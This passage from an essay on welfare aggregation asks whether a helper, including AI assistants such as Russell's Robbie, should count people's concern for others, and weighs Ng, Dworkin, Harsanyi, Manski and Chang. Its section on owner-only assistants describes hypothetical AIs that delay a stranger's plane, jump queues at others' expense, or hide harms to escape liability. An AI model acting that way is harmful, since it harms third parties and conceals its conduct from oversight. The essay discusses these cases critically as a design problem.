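Some economists told Ng that nobody has concern of the second kind, because a person who chooses to help must be happier for it. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a very pleasant life. You will forget everything after pressing, so you can't feel guilty or proud. Ng would press the second button without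 hesitation and thinks most people would too. An egoist could say that people imagine the guilt anyway, but it would be odd to give up a trillion units of happiness to avoid a feeling they know they won't have.

Ng also argues that happiness is the only thing that ultimately matters. People who think knowledge or real friendship is also good for a person can reject this and still accept his point about double counting. They need only agree that Ana's well-being is not the same as her getting everything she wants.

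The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that just knowing a minority lives among them upsets them. Ng's principle counts this distress if it is real, because it is part of the majority's well-being. Ng accepts that we may have to disregard such feelings in practice, because counting them would be difficult and could have bad side effects. But this makes the minority's protection depend on side effects, when most people would say that the majority's distress is no reason to remove anyone.

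### Preferences about what others get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would ignore Ana's concern for Ben whether or not it made her happy. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains that Dworkin distinguishes *personal preferences*, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external preferences*, which are about what other people get. A white applicant's preference that a law school exclude black students is personal if he holds it because exclusion improves his own chances, and external if he holds it because he despises black people.

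Dworkin thinks utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally. He argues that counting external preferences would destroy this equality, since a person's chances of getting what he wanted would depend on how much other people liked him, as happens to the hermit.

Two other legal scholars, H. L. A. Hart and Edwin Baker, reply that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who have them. Ana wants her heating fixed and also wants Ben to do well. A helper that ignores the second wish counts only some of what she wants but everything Ben wants. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin has to prove, and Dworkin later wrote that the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

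Whether anything counts twice depends on what the helper is adding up. If it is adding up benefits, Ben's benefit of 8 counts twice, once in full as his own and again at half weight as part of Ana's. If it is adding up wishes, nothing counts twice, because Ana and Ben each have their own wish, like two voters who support the same candidate. The hermit's case is a better argument for leaving concern out, because his pain is as bad as anyone else's and he loses only because he has no friends.

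### Spite and favouritism

The economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for a person depends on that person's own preferences, corrected for mistakes. In 1977 he counted people's concern for their family and friends among these preferences, but excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

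The formula shows why a helper that adds up full preferences needs some such exclusion. Suppose three neighbours each have a λ of −0.5 towards Ben. The total weight on his well-being is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the helper would break his oven even if this didn't improve anyone else's well-being. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that real people's hatred is never strong enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. Chang answers that even weak hatred can outweigh it if enough people share it, as with Ben's three neighbours.

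Excluding spite protects Ben's oven but not people whom others merely overlook. If ten people each have a λ of 0.5 towards the other nine, each of them counts 5.5 times, while an outsider counts once, although nobody wishes him harm. Chang gives the example of a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be left out, including kind ones.

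These positions lead to different repairs:

| Whose rule | Ben's gain gives Ana 4 units of pleasure | Ana cares about Ben but feels no better |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Oven, 12 to 10 | Heating, 10 to 8 |
| Dworkin, and Harsanyi's later view | Heating, 10 to 8 | Heating, 10 to 8 |
| Harsanyi in 1977 | Oven, 12 to 10 | Oven, 12 to 10 |

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of adding up preferences. *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism* (Kaneko and Nzitat, 2007) sets it out. Suppose that every person's preferences, and society's, meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

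The helper can't tell from this which repair to make, because the theorem doesn't specify the weights. If Ana's full preference gets a weight of 1 and Ben's gets 0.5, the sum is (w_A + 0.5w_B) + 0.5w_B = w_A + w_B, their total well-being.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by asking what you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone. If you might be Ana or Ben, the heating gives you 5 units of well-being on average and the oven gives you 4. If you count satisfied preferences instead, the heating gives you 5 and the oven 6. Your choice therefore depends on whether you count Ana's concern for Ben as part of what makes her life go well.

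### Taking people's preferences as they are

*What is the General Welfare?* (Manski 2025) argues that economists should include more of what people care about when they evaluate policies. Economists usually assume that people care only about what happens to themselves. For example, the standard theory of income tax began with a model in which people value only their own consumption and leisure. That model counts a higher tax only as a loss for someone who would gladly pay it to help the poor.

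Manski thinks economists who do this are replacing society's values with their own. He wants them to recognise that people care in various ways about how well others do, and also have *deontological* preferences, which concern their own and others' actions rather than the results. People may even have preferences about how a society should combine preferences. He does not recommend a particular way of combining them, so his view doesn't commit him to fixing the oven.

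He quotes another economist, Marc Fleurbaey, who justifies the usual practice by saying that a person's share of resources shouldn't depend on how many people wish him well or ill. That is a good reason to leave out Ana's concern for Ben, but it doesn't apply to everything Manski wants to include. Suppose Ana places a value of 3 on keeping her rule of sharing, for reasons unrelated to how she or anyone else feels. This 3 isn't already part of anyone's well-being, so a helper that includes it counts it only once. To leave it out, the helper would need a different reason, such as Ng's view that a broken rule matters only if it makes somebody less happy.

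Chang suggests, as a compromise, that a moral view should count when it concerns how a person wants to live, but not when it concerns how others should live. Someone who objects to pornography on moral grounds can ask not to encounter it in the street, but her objection doesn't count against what her neighbours read at home. By this test, Ana's rule counts when it governs her own sharing, but not when she wants to impose it on Ben.

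### Russell's robot for several people

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell lists the question of how a helpful machine should decide between people as an open problem. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes a robot, Robbie, that serves two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's utility is

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B

where C_AB is her *caring factor* for Bob, which is the same thing as λ. Bob's utility has the same form, and Robbie maximises the sum of the two. Robbie would therefore fix Ben's oven.

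Alice's caring factor applies to Bob's well-being, not to his whole utility, which might itself include care for her. If each cared about the other's whole utility, the calculation would be circular. It could still be solved with both factors at 0.5, giving Alice a utility of (w_A + 0.5w_B) / 0.75, but with both at 1 the denominator is zero and there is no solution.

Russell recognises that Robbie will typically leave the kinder person with less. But his formula doesn't support his claim that this person would be at peace with the result and would even resist any transfer back because it would make him less happy overall.

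Suppose Robbie divides 10 dollars between Ana and Ben, and each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their money, so a dollar matters more to whoever has less. Ben's well-being again counts 1.5 times as much as Ana's, so Robbie gives Ben 6 dollars and Ana 4.

| Ana's money | Ben's money | Value to Ana, including her concern for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.41 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 2.50 |

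Ana would prefer an equal split, and would like 6.67 dollars best of all. Whatever numbers were chosen, she would want more than Robbie gives her. At the split with the highest total utility, moving a few cents hardly changes that total. Ben cares only about himself, so he loses when the cents go to Ana, and she must gain about as much as he loses.

Ana would therefore do better to hide her kindness. If she convinced Robbie that her λ was zero, it would divide the money equally. If she convinced it that her λ was −0.5, it would give her $6.67, the amount she likes best. People in an assistance game know that the machine is learning from them, and Russell points out that they may act differently to teach it. They could also do so to mislead it. A machine that added up only well-being would give Ana no reason to seem unkind, though she might still exaggerate how much she needed the money.

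Robbie also has to compare Ana's well-being with Ben's, which the economist William Stanley Jevons thought impossible. But Russell suspects that people's scales of well-being typically don't differ by very large factors, and that machines could learn about them from behaviour and perhaps from neuroscience. Ana's λ helps little here, because it shows how much weight she gives to Ben's well-being, not how much he feels.

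### Envy and pride

Russell thinks people wish each other ill more often out of envy and pride than out of sadism. Envy is unhappiness at having less than someone else, and pride is pleasure at having more. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children.

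If E is Alice's envy of Bob and P is her pride, Russell's formula becomes

U_A = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

which rearranges to

U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

Envy and pride make a person value their own well-being more and the other person's less. Suppose Ana and Ben don't care about each other, but Ben envies Ana with an E of 0.5. Fixing the heating is worth 10 to her and −5 to him, a total of 5. Fixing the oven is worth nothing to her and 12 to him, a total of 12. So a robot that adds up full preferences fixes the oven for Ben if he is envious, just as it does if Ana is kind.

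Russell suggests that designers should give no weight to the wish to see others suffer. His slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* include pride and envy among the preferences to "zero out". He is more hesitant about those two in his book, where he warns that they may be essential to people's self-esteem and that it may be hard for a machine to separate them from a lack of care.

Removing envy could be hard because different combinations of C and E can produce the same trade-offs. If Ana has a C of 0.8 and an E of 0.5, her utility is 1.5w_A + 0.3w_B, so she cares about Ben a fifth as much as about herself. She would make the same trade-offs if she had a C of 0.2 and no envy. Once the robot removes the envy, her weight towards Ben should be 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but the robot can't tell from her trade-offs which case applies.

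If Ana's E were 1 instead, her utility would be 2w_A − 0.2w_B, and she would seem slightly spiteful. A robot that replaced the negative weight on w_B with zero would conclude that she was indifferent to Ben, although without the envy she would care about him a great deal. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. If Ana feels envy only when Ben has more than she does, an observer might be able to distinguish her envy from her concern for him by comparing how she treats him when he is ahead and when he is behind.

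### Assistants that serve only their owners

A designer could avoid adding up different people's preferences by giving each person an assistant that serves only them. Russell imagines that Harriet has such an assistant and has forgotten that her anniversary dinner clashes with an important meeting. The assistant delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. It would not do this for an owner who cared about other people, so assistants of this kind do more for owners who care less about others.

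For example, suppose an assistant can jump a queue, which benefits its owner by 2 and harms the people waiting by a total of 3. It will jump the queue for any owner whose λ towards those people is below 2/3.

Russell doubts that laws would solve the problem. If owners had to pay for any harm, their assistants would have a reason to hide it, and clever machines would find many unpleasant things to do that no law forbids. In a summary of the book, the AI researcher Rohin Shah is less worried about a world in which everyone has such an assistant, because people already penalise each other for breaking social norms and their assistants could help enforce those norms. He thinks the result depends on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to catch people breaking them.

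An assistant that cared equally about everyone would have the opposite fault. In an example from Russell, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot tells her that people in Somalia need its help more, then leaves. People wouldn't buy such a robot, so it would end up helping no one. Russell calls this the *Somalia problem* and suggests that robots will need some loyalty to their owners, perhaps in proportion to what the owners paid.

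It is hard to choose how much extra weight an assistant should give its owner's well-being. Suppose it multiplies the owner's well-being by *k* and gives everyone else's a weight of 1. It refuses to jump the queue only if *k* is below 1.5. If cooking dinner does 2 units of good for Harriet and the same hour could do 50 for a stranger, it stays and cooks only if *k* is above 25. No value of *k* gives both results. People seem to want an assistant that won't harm others for its owner's sake but doesn't have to help everyone who needs help more than its owner does.

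In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. A good assistant respects other people's values, so it might refuse to harm anyone directly and might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone. They want society to decide these standards and don't give a complete list, so much of the hard work remains. But their approach doesn't require a single number to settle every conflict between the user and everyone else.

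### Which preferences did people report?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that AI researchers often aim to satisfy people's *self-regarding* preferences, which concern only what is best for themselves. They cite Russell's book as an example, although his caring factors are an exception. Many of our preferences are not self-regarding. For example, a parent wants her child to do well, and a feminist wants society to treat women equally.

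They distinguish three kinds of preference that designers can confuse:

- *Welfare preferences* are about a person's own well-being and leave out everyone else's.
- *All-things-considered preferences* are about what is best overall, including social and moral considerations.
- *Elicited preferences* are whatever people express when a researcher or company asks them.

In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are a fair guide to what users would enjoy, but not to whether the company should offer the model, since the users weren't asked to think about the writers. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

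The same confusion can cause double counting again. Suppose the helper asks everyone in a building which repair it should make. Considerate residents may take their neighbours' interests into account, while selfish ones consider only their own. If the helper adds up the answers as though each measured only that resident's well-being, it gives extra weight to people with considerate neighbours. It would do better to ask each resident how much a repair would improve their own life. If it also wants to know what they think is fair, it should ask that separately.

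### Deciding for one person and for several

A helper that works for Ana alone overrides her if it leaves out her concern for others. If Ana is altruistic and the helper chose X over Y by counting only her own money, she would be right to complain.

Chang objects to Dworkin with the example of environmentalists who recycle because they think it is right. A planner who ignored every preference based on moral beliefs would see their recycling only as wasted effort and would have a reason to stop it. Legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who performs only because she loves to please an audience. If her wish to please others didn't count, the planner should keep her off the stage. Dworkin presumably wouldn't want either result.

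A helper that ignores people's concern for each other can override their wishes even when it is deciding for several of them. Suppose Ana's λ towards Ben is 1.5. Fixing the oven is now worth 12 to her and fixing the heating only 10, so she and Ben both want the oven fixed. A helper that adds up only well-being still gets 10 for the heating and 8 for the oven, so it fixes the heating against both their wishes. Chang proposes giving priority to anything everyone prefers and using principles of fairness only when people disagree. He accepts that this rule breaks some conditions theorists often impose on measures of social welfare.

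The helper could get the same result by offering the repair to Ana, because she would benefit most, and letting her pass it on. With a λ of 0.5 she keeps it, and with a λ of 1.5 she gives it to Ben. Her concern for him then affects only what she does with her own repair. The popular woman's friends can likewise give her their own turns but not the hermit's.

This works only if each person has a share to give away. If a town must choose between a park and a clinic, a resident might enjoy the park but want her sick neighbours to have the clinic, and she has no share to give them. The helper can count the clinic's benefit to the neighbours once, as theirs, but it should also have a way to find out whether most residents would give up the park so that their sick neighbours could have the clinic.
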